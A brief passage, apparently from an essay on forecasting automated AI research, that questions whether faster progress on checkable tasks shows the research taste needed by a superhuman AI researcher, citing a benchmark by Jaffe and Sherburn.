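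However, the faster pace may come mostly from work that agents can check, and a Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to choose good questions. Research taste has improved quickly on Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, but their main tasks also had a clear score.
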